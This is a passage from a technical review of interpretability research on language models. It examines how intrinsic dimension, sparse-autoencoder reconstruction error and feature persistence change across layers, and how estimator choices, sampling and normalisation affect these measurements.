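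The dimension was in the tens at most, around a hundredth of the width or less. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models had another peak near the end, which was usually smaller but in OLMo was as high as the first.

Two controls connect the main peak to what the models learned about language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the order of the tokens in the source texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The layers around the peak were also the first to do reasonably well on tests of syntactic and semantic information.

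Later work found similar peaks with other texts and methods. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle of the network in every model, and again late in the network in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension in six smaller models on Wikipedia text, using TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that uses the distances to several neighbours instead of two. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models.

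| Model | Width, $n$ | Layers | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE | Last layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks are all between 19 and 22, although the widest models are almost three times as wide as the narrowest. Switching from TwoNN to MLE changes a peak more than switching from the smallest model to the largest, so a peak's exact height is hard to interpret without knowing which estimator was used.

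The profile also depends on where in the layer researchers measure. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096. Their estimates, from three estimators, ranged from about 5 to 37. MLP outputs had a clear hump, while the residual stream changed more gradually. The hump was sharp for questions about cause and effect and flatter for science questions, and it appeared only where a model did clearly better than guessing.

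Some language models have no peak in intrinsic dimension, even on a task where others do. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention layer to a peak of 14 near layer 16, while Llama 2 7B had no peak.

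### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising part of these profiles can't reflect a rise in intrinsic dimension. Nearly every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor. They prove that such a function can't raise the intrinsic dimension, when this is defined as the dimension in the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods. Because the estimates do rise, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimators don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

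This conclusion is right about the dimension in the limit for image classifiers, where the measurements cover everything a layer passes on. The theorem is a weaker objection to the language-model profiles, because most of them use only the last token. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so a token's activation isn't a function of its activation at the previous layer alone. The dimension at one position could therefore rise even if the dimension of the whole sequence couldn't.

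For language models, Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so a layer has finitely many possible activations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. This is correct, but it mainly shows that the strict definition isn't useful for language models. In practice, we want to know how many directions matter at the distances between sampled texts, and that number can rise with depth.

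A sheet that varies by 1 in two directions and by 0.001 in 20 others has a true dimension of 22, but the estimate from a moderate number of points is about 2. If the next layer multiplies the 20 thin directions by 1,000, the estimate rises to roughly 22, although neither the true dimension nor the information in the activations has changed. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the reverse case, in which stretching one coordinate enough lowers the measured dimension to one.

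Schulte and Rügamer attribute the profiles to how evenly variance is spread over directions. They measured Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and found that the entropy of the variance shares rose and fell much as the Gride estimates did. They saw a similar match in image models. This is hard to reconcile with Ansuini and colleagues' earlier finding that linear measures don't reproduce the hump, although a count of principal components and an entropy can behave differently on the same data.

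Another measure based on variance fell with depth in BERT, an older language model, and in a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Hadfield (2026) derived it in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* by applying TwoNN to Gaussian clouds with unequal variances.

### Sample size and underestimation

The relative random error of a TwoNN estimate is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 1% with 10,000 independent points. The bias is much larger when the true dimension is high, and Schulte and Rügamer's tests with known dimensions show that it grows drastically as the dimension increases.

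For 10,000 points spread evenly over a sphere, the expected TwoNN estimate is about 17 if the true dimension is 20, 57 if it is 100, and 220 if it is 1,000. The estimates are too low because TwoNN assumes that a point's two nearest neighbours lie in a small region around it, but with 1,000 dimensions even the nearest neighbour is about 94% as far away as a random point.

On this ideal sphere, an estimate of 20 would correspond to a true dimension of about 24, so underestimation alone wouldn't reduce hundreds of dimensions to an estimate of 20. But real activations are clustered and uneven, and their true dimension is unknown. Joshi and colleagues describe the available estimators as noisy and the results as weak estimates.

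### Which texts are neighbours

The choice of texts can reverse a comparison of dimensions. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But their sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words from each class, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

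The reason is that activations for the same word in different contexts form clusters. If all the neighbours that Gride uses are examples of the same word, it measures how that word's activation varies with context. If they are examples of other words, it measures how the words are arranged relative to each other. Osman and colleagues worked out where the change happens. With $N$ samples divided equally among $w$ words, each cluster has $N/w$ members. The farther neighbour, number $2s$, has to come from another word once

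$$2s \ge \frac{N}{w}$$

With 10,000 samples, this happens at 625 different nouns if the farther neighbour is the 16th, and at about 20 if it is the 512th. In all eight models tested, the measured dimension changed where the formula predicted. Using more nouns lowered the dimension on one side of the change and raised it on the other.

These clusters are a real example of the pieces in the argument about sparse features. An estimator can measure the structure within a piece or how the pieces are arranged, depending on the sample and the neighbourhood size.

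The mid-depth peak persisted in this test whether neighbours were mostly the same word or different ones. A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, but only near the transition between the two cases. The clusters in those layers were less separate, so neighbours from other words came in earlier than the formula requires. Osman and colleagues therefore consider the late peak an artefact. The late peaks in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen might have the same cause, because ordinary text repeats common words many times and rare ones hardly at all.

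The size of the neighbourhood can vary within a single profile. Cheng and colleagues chose $s$ by eye for every combination of model, corpus and layer, looking for a range where the estimate was stable. They report that their results are robust to this choice. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) likewise uses a separate $s$ for each model. Adjusting $s$ is a sensible way to avoid noise, but a difference between two layers or models could then be partly a difference in scale.

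Mabrok also recorded every position in each passage, for about 1,800 activations per layer, while Cheng and colleagues took only the last token of each text. Some of a token's nearest neighbours in Mabrok's data may therefore come from the same passage and share most of its context, so the points aren't independent. That makes the two studies' peaks hard to compare.

The massive activations described in the previous section are less of a problem for TwoNN than for $F$ if they occur on only a few tokens, because each token contributes one ratio to the average. They are a severe problem for linear measures. If one direction has 90% of the variance, the participation ratio can't be above 1.24, however the remaining variance is distributed. TwoNN would also give a low estimate if the dominant direction varied strongly among ordinary tokens, because a token's nearest neighbours would then be the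 tokens with similar values along that direction.

Two studies of Llama 3 8B on MMLU disagree about whether worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on similar questions) leads to a higher intrinsic dimension. When Doimo and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, the peak dimension rose from 14 to 16.5. After fine-tuning, it was 21. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) found the opposite, with a lower dimension after fine-tuning than with examples. It used TwoNN on 5,000 prompts, while Doimo and colleagues used Gride with $s = 16$, and the two studies also used different prompts and fine-tuning data. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

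### What a mid-depth peak can show about M

A peak that appears across different estimators, neighbourhood sizes and texts is good evidence that the network spreads inputs over more directions in its middle layers. The controls with untrained models and shuffled text show that language models learn to do this with real language.

The shuffled text is also the clearest evidence that the peak doesn't measure $M$, if $M$ means the number of features a layer has learned to represent. Shuffling the input doesn't alter the network's weights, so the middle layers can still represent the same features. It does change which features are active and how freely their values vary, so the measured dimension can change a lot while $M$ stays the same. The same is true of the five worked examples that raised the peak in Llama 3 8B.

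A higher dimension in the middle layers could mean that more features are active at once, that their values depend less on one another, or that the network amplifies existing variations. None of these requires the layer to represent more features, and it could even represent fewer. In the simple model with freely varying values, a layer with a million features, 20 of them active, has a local dimension of 20, while a layer with 10,000 features, 40 of them active, has a local dimension of 40.

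The estimates don't seem to measure $k$ in practice either. The SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-70M had between 54 and 108 active latents per token, whereas the TwoNN estimate for the slightly larger Pythia-160M peaked at about 22. These are different models, and active latents aren't the same as active features, but one would expect the dimension to be lower if many features vary together or contribute little to the distances between tokens. Comparing dimension and sparsity at the same layers of one model would be a better test. The next section covers how the two relate to SAE error.

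## How sparse reconstruction changes from layer to layer

SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity reconstruct some layers much better than others, and some layers gain much more from a larger dictionary. In the two models with the best data, both reconstruction quality and the gain from a larger dictionary change regularly with depth, and the dimension and curvature of a layer's activations predict much of the change. However, two layers with the same number of features can differ in all these ways.

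### A scaling law for every layer

Gao and colleagues fitted their scaling law at one layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted a version of it at every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), using the 844 residual-stream SAEs in *Gemma Scope*. They worked in two stages, starting with a separate fit for each layer:

$$\ln L = a + b \ln D + c \ln k + g \ln D \ln k$$

This is the GPT-4 law without the error floor, and its width exponent at sparsity $k$ is $\alpha(k) = -(b + g \ln k)$. They then used linear regression to test whether four geometric measurements of a layer, including its intrinsic dimension and curvature, predict the layer's exponent at $k = 50$.

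Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model. At a fixed $k$, the exponent is then essentially the slope between two points:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\ln(L_{\text{small}}/L_{\text{large}})}{\ln(D_{\text{large}}/D_{\text{small}})}$$

If the error fell from 0.30 to 0.25 when the dictionary quadrupled, for example, the exponent would be 0.13.

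Zaher and colleagues measured geometry and error on different web documents, with 50,000 activations per layer for each, to keep quirks of one sample from making the two match. Repeating the error measurements on Wikipedia text hardly changed the exponents.

In both models, the error rises through the early layers, peaks around mid-depth, dips, and then rises sharply at the last layers. This pattern is the same at every level of sparsity. The width exponent is high at the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, and peaks at a relative depth of about 5/6, so a larger dictionary reduces error relatively little in the middle layers.

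The high exponent at the input is doubtful in the 9B model. At layers 0 and 1, the larger dictionary had a higher error than the smaller one at $k = 50$, so a direct comparison would give a negative exponent.

The training budgets could also distort the exponents. *Gemma Scope* used 4 billion tokens for the smallest dictionaries, 8 billion for the middle sizes and 16 billion for those with a million latents. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence grow as about $D^{0.65}$. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16,000 latents, the larger dictionaries in the 9B comparison were trained on about half the tokens they needed, and the million-latent ones on about a quarter. If short training worsens reconstruction more at some layers, those layers would appear to have lower exponents.

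### What curvature means here

A curved surface looks flat up close but bends away from any flat sheet over longer distances. To measure this, Zaher and colleagues fit a flat sheet to a point's 30 nearest neighbours, setting the sheet's dimension to the layer's estimated intrinsic dimension, and find the share of the neighbours' variance that lies outside the sheet. They repeat this with 200 neighbours and average the increase in the share over points to get the layer's curvature.

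On a circle of radius 1, a tangent line misses 0.15% of the variance of an arc that extends 0.1 to each side of the point of contact, and 3.7% if the arc extends 0.5 to each side. The measured curvature is the difference between these, about 0.035. For a straight line, the measured curvature would be zero.

In the 9B model, curvature alone explains 93% of the variation in the width exponent across layers, and layers with higher curvature tend to have lower exponents. The figure falls to 87% when each layer is predicted from a regression fitted to the other 41. In the 2B model, both figures are 98%. Intrinsic dimension alone explains 81% of the variation in the 9B model and 88% in the 2B model.

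The curvature measure can also be high for flat data. Thirty neighbours span at most 30 directions, so a sheet of about 20 dimensions always fits them fairly well, but 200 neighbours can span many more directions. Suppose a point's neighbours are spread evenly around it in 100 directions, with no bending. The procedure limits the sheet to 29 dimensions, which would miss about 1% of the variance among 30 neighbours but about 44% among 200, so the measured curvature would be about 0.43.

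That is an extreme case, but the same problem arises whenever the estimated dimension is too low, and the usual estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions. Sparse features could have a similar effect even without curved manifolds, because a larger neighbourhood includes tokens with more combinations of active features, which span more directions. High "curvature" in a layer could therefore partly reflect how many features are active and how they combine.

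### Geometry or just depth?

Geometry and the exponent both change smoothly with depth, so a strong correlation between them is unsurprising. To test whether geometry helps predict the exponent beyond what depth alone explains, Zaher and colleagues divided the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted the exponents in each block from the other blocks, leaving out the layers next to the predicted block. A negative score means the prediction was worse than guessing the average exponent.

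| Predictor | 2B: fit to all layers | 2B: held-out blocks | 9B: fit to all layers | 9B: held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

(These scores use the direct slope between the two dictionary sizes and errors on Wikipedia text, so they differ slightly from the percentages above.)

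Geometry predicts held-out blocks clearly better than curves in depth do, but the comparison favors geometry. The curves have to extrapolate to layers they were not fitted to, whereas the geometric measurements come from the held-out layers themselves. In another test, Zaher and colleagues removed everything that the spline in depth could explain and tried to predict the remainder from geometry. This failed in both models, as did the reverse test. The spline had left only 1.5% and 0.8% of the variance unexplained, so there was little to predict.

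They also shifted the exponent profile along the layers, which keeps its smoothness but breaks its alignment with geometry. The real alignment beat every shifted one. With 26 and 41 possible alignments, the p-values are 0.038 and 0.024, the lowest possible in this test.

A regression fitted on the 2B model also predicted the 9B exponents well, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 for curvature alone. Fitting on the 9B model and predicting the 2B exponents gave 0.97. This is good evidence that the relationship is not just an accident of one model, but both models belong to one family, and the same team trained all the SAEs in the same way.

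### Rates and floors

The exponents above come from a fit without an error floor. If a layer has a floor, the error falls less steeply, and a fit without one gives too low an exponent. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model, because only those have at least three dictionary sizes.

At the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent fitted without a floor falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increases. When fitted with a floor, it is between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three. So the dictionary removes the reducible part of the error at almost the same rate at each layer, and the apparent difference comes from the floor.

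This also means that an apparent match with GPT-4 is probably a coincidence. Zaher and colleagues point out that the exponents at 5/6 depth are within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. But the GPT-4 exponent comes from a fit with a floor, and the comparable exponents in the 2B model are about twice as high.

In each model, ranking the three layers by fitted floor gives the same order as ranking them by dimension and curvature. Three layers would match a given order by chance one time in six, so this is only suggestive, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. They also filtered out 9% of the data points before fitting, mostly at the two largest dictionary sizes, which are the most informative about a floor.

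A simple calculation shows why dimension and curvature might have different effects. Suppose an SAE approximates a $d$-dimensional surface with flat patches, and that the number of patches is proportional to $D$. The radius of a patch is then proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. At distance $r$ from a patch's centre, the surface has bent away by about $\kappa r^2/2$, where $\kappa$ is its curvature, so

$$\text{squared error} \propto \kappa^2 r^4 \propto \kappa^2 D^{-4/d}$$

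The dimension sets the exponent, which is 0.4 for $d = 10$ and 0.2 for $d = 20$. The curvature multiplies the error by the same factor at every dictionary size, so it doesn't change the exponent.

### The experiment with synthetic surfaces

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 surfaces in which the two varied independently. Each surface started as a flat sheet of 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. They bent all but 13 of the sheets by adding 256 random waves, whose size controlled the curvature. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and five dictionary sizes, from 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule for every size.

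Among the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, and dimension explained 23%. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

They left out surfaces with six dimensions or fewer because 32 latents can cover those completely. A $d$-dimensional surface can bend into up to $d(d+1)/2$ extra directions near a point, so covering all its directions there takes up to $d + d(d+1)/2$ active latents. That is up to 27 for six dimensions and 35 for seven. For a layer with 15 dimensions it is up to 135, well above the $k$ of 50 in the Gemma comparison.

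From this, Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves an error that even an infinite dictionary can't remove. I don't think that follows, because an infinite dictionary could reconstruct everything, as noted earlier, and the error in the patch calculation also eventually goes to zero. They have better support for their more cautious conclusion that the error from curvature shrinks only slowly over the dictionary sizes people can train.

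These surfaces are smooth sheets on which every direction is in use at every point, so they contain no sparse features. Yet their scaling curves differ as much as those of real layers. A difference between two layers' curves is therefore not enough to show a difference in their features.

### Equal numbers of features, different exponents

The exponent also depends on how common the features are. The table uses the frequency-ordered model from the section on error curves, where a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger share of rare features. It lists the errors of ideal dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents for four invented layers, and the exponent calculated from each layer's two errors. In one layer, curved structure adds 0.10 to the error at both sizes.

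| Number of features, $M$ | Frequency parameter, $\alpha$ | Error from curvature | Error, 16,384 latents | Error, 65,536 latents | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.61 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.41 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.23 |

The three layers with a million features have exponents of 0.61, 0.41 and 0.15, and the layer with a billion features has an exponent of 0.23. Having more features lowers the measured exponent in this model, but a moderate amount of curvature lowers it further than multiplying the number of features by a thousand does.

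The low exponents in Gemma's middle layers are consistent with more features there, a larger share of rare features, or more curvature. Two dictionary sizes per layer aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### How many features are active at each layer

Before large SAE releases existed, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to estimate how many features are active on a typical token at each layer. They learned dictionaries for four small versions of BERT, with 16 latents for every dimension of the layer. Counting the active latents directly overestimated the number of active features in synthetic data, so they used a weighted measure instead:

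$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i}{\lambda\, z_{\max}}$$

The numerator is the training loss, averaged over tokens, and $z_{\max}$ is the average strength of a token's strongest latent. If the reconstruction is perfect and all active latents are equally strong, the measure equals $k$.

The embeddings were the sparsest. The estimated number of active features rose with depth, then fell in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect more high-level features, and that the last layers keep only the ones needed for the prediction.

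This was a reasonable early result, but the measure has a limited range. On synthetic data with a known number of active features, it was accurate up to about 20 and then levelled off, so large differences between denser layers might not show up. It also depends on how unequal the latents' strengths are. Ten latents at strength 1 give a value of 10, but if one of them grows to strength 5, the value falls to 2.8. A layer with one dominant feature would therefore look very sparse even if many others were active.

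The BERT result also doesn't clearly hold for Gemma, where SAEs do worse on the last layers rather than better. The models differ in size and task (BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one), so the results don't directly contradict each other. The measure estimates $k$, and a layer with fewer active features could still represent more features in total.

### Live latents and frontiers in public releases

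A simpler approach is to train the same SAE at every layer and count the latents that ever activate. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, with two dictionary sizes at four sites in each of 32 layers, all with $k = 50$. However, they used a target of about 10% inactive latents as a guide when training. To the extent that they hit that target, every dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 29,500 live ones, whatever the layer contains.

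The target also depends on the sample, since He and colleagues call a latent inactive if it doesn't activate in 100,000 tokens. A good latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would usually count as inactive. Gao and colleagues used a cutoff of 10 million tokens, under which most such latents would count as live.

When live-latent counts differ between layers, the reason may be how the activations are distributed. In ESM3, a protein model, more than 80% of latents were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones, so the number of live latents differed at least fourfold even though the SAE and training settings were the same. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links dead latents to activation dimensions with large, nearly constant values on every token. The same search over settings produced SAEs without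 dead latents for every language model in the study, though each was tested at only one middle layer. A high death rate therefore isn't inevitable in language models, and a low live count is weak evidence that a layer has few features.

The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. *ELROND* (2026) gives an example from an image generator, using the gradients for a single concept instead of a layer's activations. With $k$ fixed at 32, increasing the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents raised the number of live latents from 1,497 to 9,228. The live share fell from 73% to 14%, but the count was still growing by about 40% with each doubling. A low live share therefore doesn't mean the count has reached a limit.

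Counting only the latents that recur across seeds doesn't remove this dependence, as the results of Gerasimov and colleagues showed.

Comparing layers by their full sparsity-reconstruction frontiers avoids relying on a single value of $k$. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs with different sparsity penalties at each layer and site, and report that performance varies smoothly through both Gemma models. Comparing frontiers can show that one layer is harder to reconstruct than another at every sparsity level. It doesn't explain why, and a frontier for one dictionary size doesn't show how the error would change with more latents.

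The later releases only partly fill this gap. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on all layers of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter chat model, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels at four layers, and a smaller range at every layer. Fitting a floor at every layer would require the wider range at all of them.

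### Activation size, constant parts and outliers

Even with a full set of dictionary sizes, layers would differ in ways that affect the measurements but have little to do with features. One difference is the size of the part of the activation that is the same for every token, which an SAE reproduces with its bias, without using any latents. If this constant part makes up 80% of a layer's average squared length, an error equal to 20% of the variance is only 4% of the squared length. In a layer with no constant part, an equally good SAE would have an error of 20% by either measure.

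Zaher and colleagues divide each token's squared error by its squared length, without first subtracting the average activation. Some of the rise and fall in their error profile could therefore come from changes in that average across layers. This might help explain why *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which divides by the variance, found the highest error at layer 22 of a 26-layer Gemma model rather than near the middle, although the two studies also used different texts. The width exponents should be less affected, because dividing all of a layer's errors by the same number leaves the slope unchanged.

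Activation size also affects training. Squared error grows with activation size but a penalty on the number of active latents doesn't, so the same $\lambda$ would give very different sparsity in layers with small and large activations. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rescale each layer's activations so that their average squared length is 1.

A few outliers can distort this correction. If one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the rest, the average squared length is 11 times that of an ordinary token. After rescaling, ordinary tokens have a squared length of only 1/11, so the same $\lambda$ weighs 11 times as heavily on them. The SAE would use fewer latents for ordinary text in that layer, which could be mistaken for a difference in the layer's features. Lieberum et al. exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which should remove some of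 the worst outliers. He et al. also exclude these tokens, and they rescale by average length instead of average squared length. In this example, that would shrink ordinary squared lengths by a factor of only 1.2.

Outliers also affect the evaluation. Zaher and colleagues got unstable results when they averaged the error over all tokens, so they dropped the 5% of tokens with the highest relative error and the 5% with the lowest. The median and other robust averages gave results similar to this trimmed average. Trimming is a sensible way to describe typical tokens, but it excludes the ones that SAEs reconstruct worst, which may include tokens with rare features.

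Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose rapidly over the next few tokens. For the residual stream, it kept rising before it levelled off. Two studies that use texts of different lengths could therefore report different errors for the same SAE.

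Finally, the right $k$ may differ between layers. Suppose two layers each represent a million equally strong features at right angles, with 40 active per token in the first layer and 100 in the second. With $k = 50$, an SAE that has a correct latent for every feature reconstructs the first layer perfectly but leaves half of the squared length unexplained in the second. Adding more correct latents wouldn't help, because the dictionary already has all the features.

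## Following features from one layer to the next

Two layers with a million features each could share all of them or none, so even exact counts at every layer would not show how many features change between layers. Because the residual stream carries features forward, one feature can appear in the dictionaries of many layers. The kind of feature also changes with depth. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents mostly reflected the tokens they were active on. In the last third, they reflected the tokens they made the model more likely to produce.

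Many features last for several layers, though their directions often drift. Estimates of how many features a layer replaces vary so much between tracking methods that they can't show whether $M$ rises or falls with depth.

### A ledger for three layers

A feature persists if two neighbouring layers both represent it. It disappears if only the earlier layer does, and appears if only the later one does. The number of features at the next layer is therefore

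$$M_{\ell+1} = M_\ell - \text{disappearing} + \text{appearing}$$

Here is an invented example:

| Layer | Carried over | New | Total | Lost before the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 120 | – |

Layers 2 and 3 have the same number of features but share only half of them. The totals for the three layers add up to 340, but if no feature returns after disappearing, there are only 200 different features, and each appears in 1.7 layers on average.

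*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) gives a similar example, in which two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third feature, present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would have 13 latents for these three features.

To follow features through a real network, researchers need a rule for when features at two layers are the same. They could require that the features have the same direction, that they are active on the same inputs, or that the same property can be read from both. These rules can give different answers for the same pair of features.

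### What a probe can count

A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher names in advance, such as whether a text is in French. It estimates the property's probability from a layer's activation:

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\ell \cdot x^\ell + b^\ell)}}$$

The probe is trained by adjusting $w^\ell$ and $b^\ell$ to make the correct labels as likely as possible. Each layer has its own probe, so a feature still counts as the same feature if its direction changes between layers. Accuracy has to be measured on texts not used in training, because a probe on 2,304 dimensions can usually fit any labels for up to 2,305 examples.

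If probes can read 150 of 200 chosen properties at layer 5 and 180 at layer 15, then 30 more of those properties are readable at layer 15. This comparison doesn't cover properties that aren't on the list.

The number of successful probes isn't a lower bound on $M$ either. Suppose a layer has ten language features at right angles, exactly one of which is active at full strength on each token. A probe can add up the directions of French, Spanish and Italian to detect Romance languages, and it can do the same for any other group. Probes can therefore read 1,022 properties from ten features, not counting the empty group and the group of all ten.

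### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, training minimises the average over tokens $t$ and layers $\ell$ of

$$\frac{\lVert x_t^\ell - \hat{x}_t^\ell \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

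Dividing by the variance prevents layers with long activation vectors from dominating. Without it, a layer with vectors ten times as long would have a hundred times the weight. Every layer uses the same encoder and decoder, so a feature counts as the same one in different layers if it keeps its direction.

To measure how long latents last, Lawson and colleagues calculated how each latent's activation was distributed over layers in eight models, including GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used $k = 32$ and 64 latents per dimension. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in layer number within a typical latent was 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents, so latents were active over a wide range of layers. But a latent's variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its total variance.

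In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is 11.9. If the two ratios are 70% and 5%, multiplying the total by both gives a variance of about 0.42 for one latent on one token. A latent equally active at two neighbouring layers would have a variance of 0.25, and one equally active at three would have 0.67. The latent therefore lasts only two or three layers on each token, but it can appear at different depths on different tokens.

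Features may last longer than their latents do. Lawson and colleagues found that activation vectors grow longer with depth, and they rescale the vectors before encoding them. A feature whose contribution to the stream stays the same size at every layer therefore gets a shrinking value. Its latent eventually drops out of the top 32, and the method records the feature as having disappeared even though it is still there.

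Changes in direction could also shorten measured lifetimes. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, an existing method that learns a transformation from each layer's activations to those of the final layer. They expected the correction to make latents active at more layers. The spread across layers grew for single tokens, but over many tokens its share of the total fell to between 37% and 41%. This doesn't rule out drifting directions, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's predictions rather than to line up every feature.

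A more direct test shows how quickly a fixed dictionary stops working. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to other layers:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

At layer 10, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the mean. One latent was active on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 but 84% to 99% at layer 10, so keeping the encoder and decoder fixed doesn't guarantee that a latent detects the same thing at different layers.

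A shared dictionary also favours long-lived features. A feature that occurs on one token in a million but persists through 12 layers provides as many training examples as a single-layer feature that occurs on 12 tokens in a million. If the dictionary is too small for all the features, it tends to leave out the rare, short-lived ones, which makes the average lifetime look too long.

### Crosscoders

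The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues introduced lets a feature change direction. It combines the activations from all layers into one set of latent values, then reconstructs each layer with separate directions:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell z + b_{\text{dec}}^\ell$$

With $d_i^\ell$ for latent $i$'s decoder direction at layer $\ell$, the loss is

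$$\sum_\ell \lVert x^\ell - \hat{x}^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$$

Features in different layers count as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. The length of $d_i^\ell$ measures how strongly latent $i$ contributes to layer $\ell$.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model, after normalising each layer separately. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Some faded suddenly, but many had substantial strength at most or all layers. The latents' directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially, even where the latents remained strong. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs, which is good evidence that neighbouring layers share structure. Lindsey and colleagues present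 these results as preliminary.

Drift could make a persistent feature look new. If a feature's direction turns by 15 degrees per layer in the same plane, its directions in neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.97. After four layers the similarity to the original direction is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Comparing only the first and last of these layers would therefore show one feature disappearing and another appearing, even though comparing each layer with the next would show a single persistent feature.

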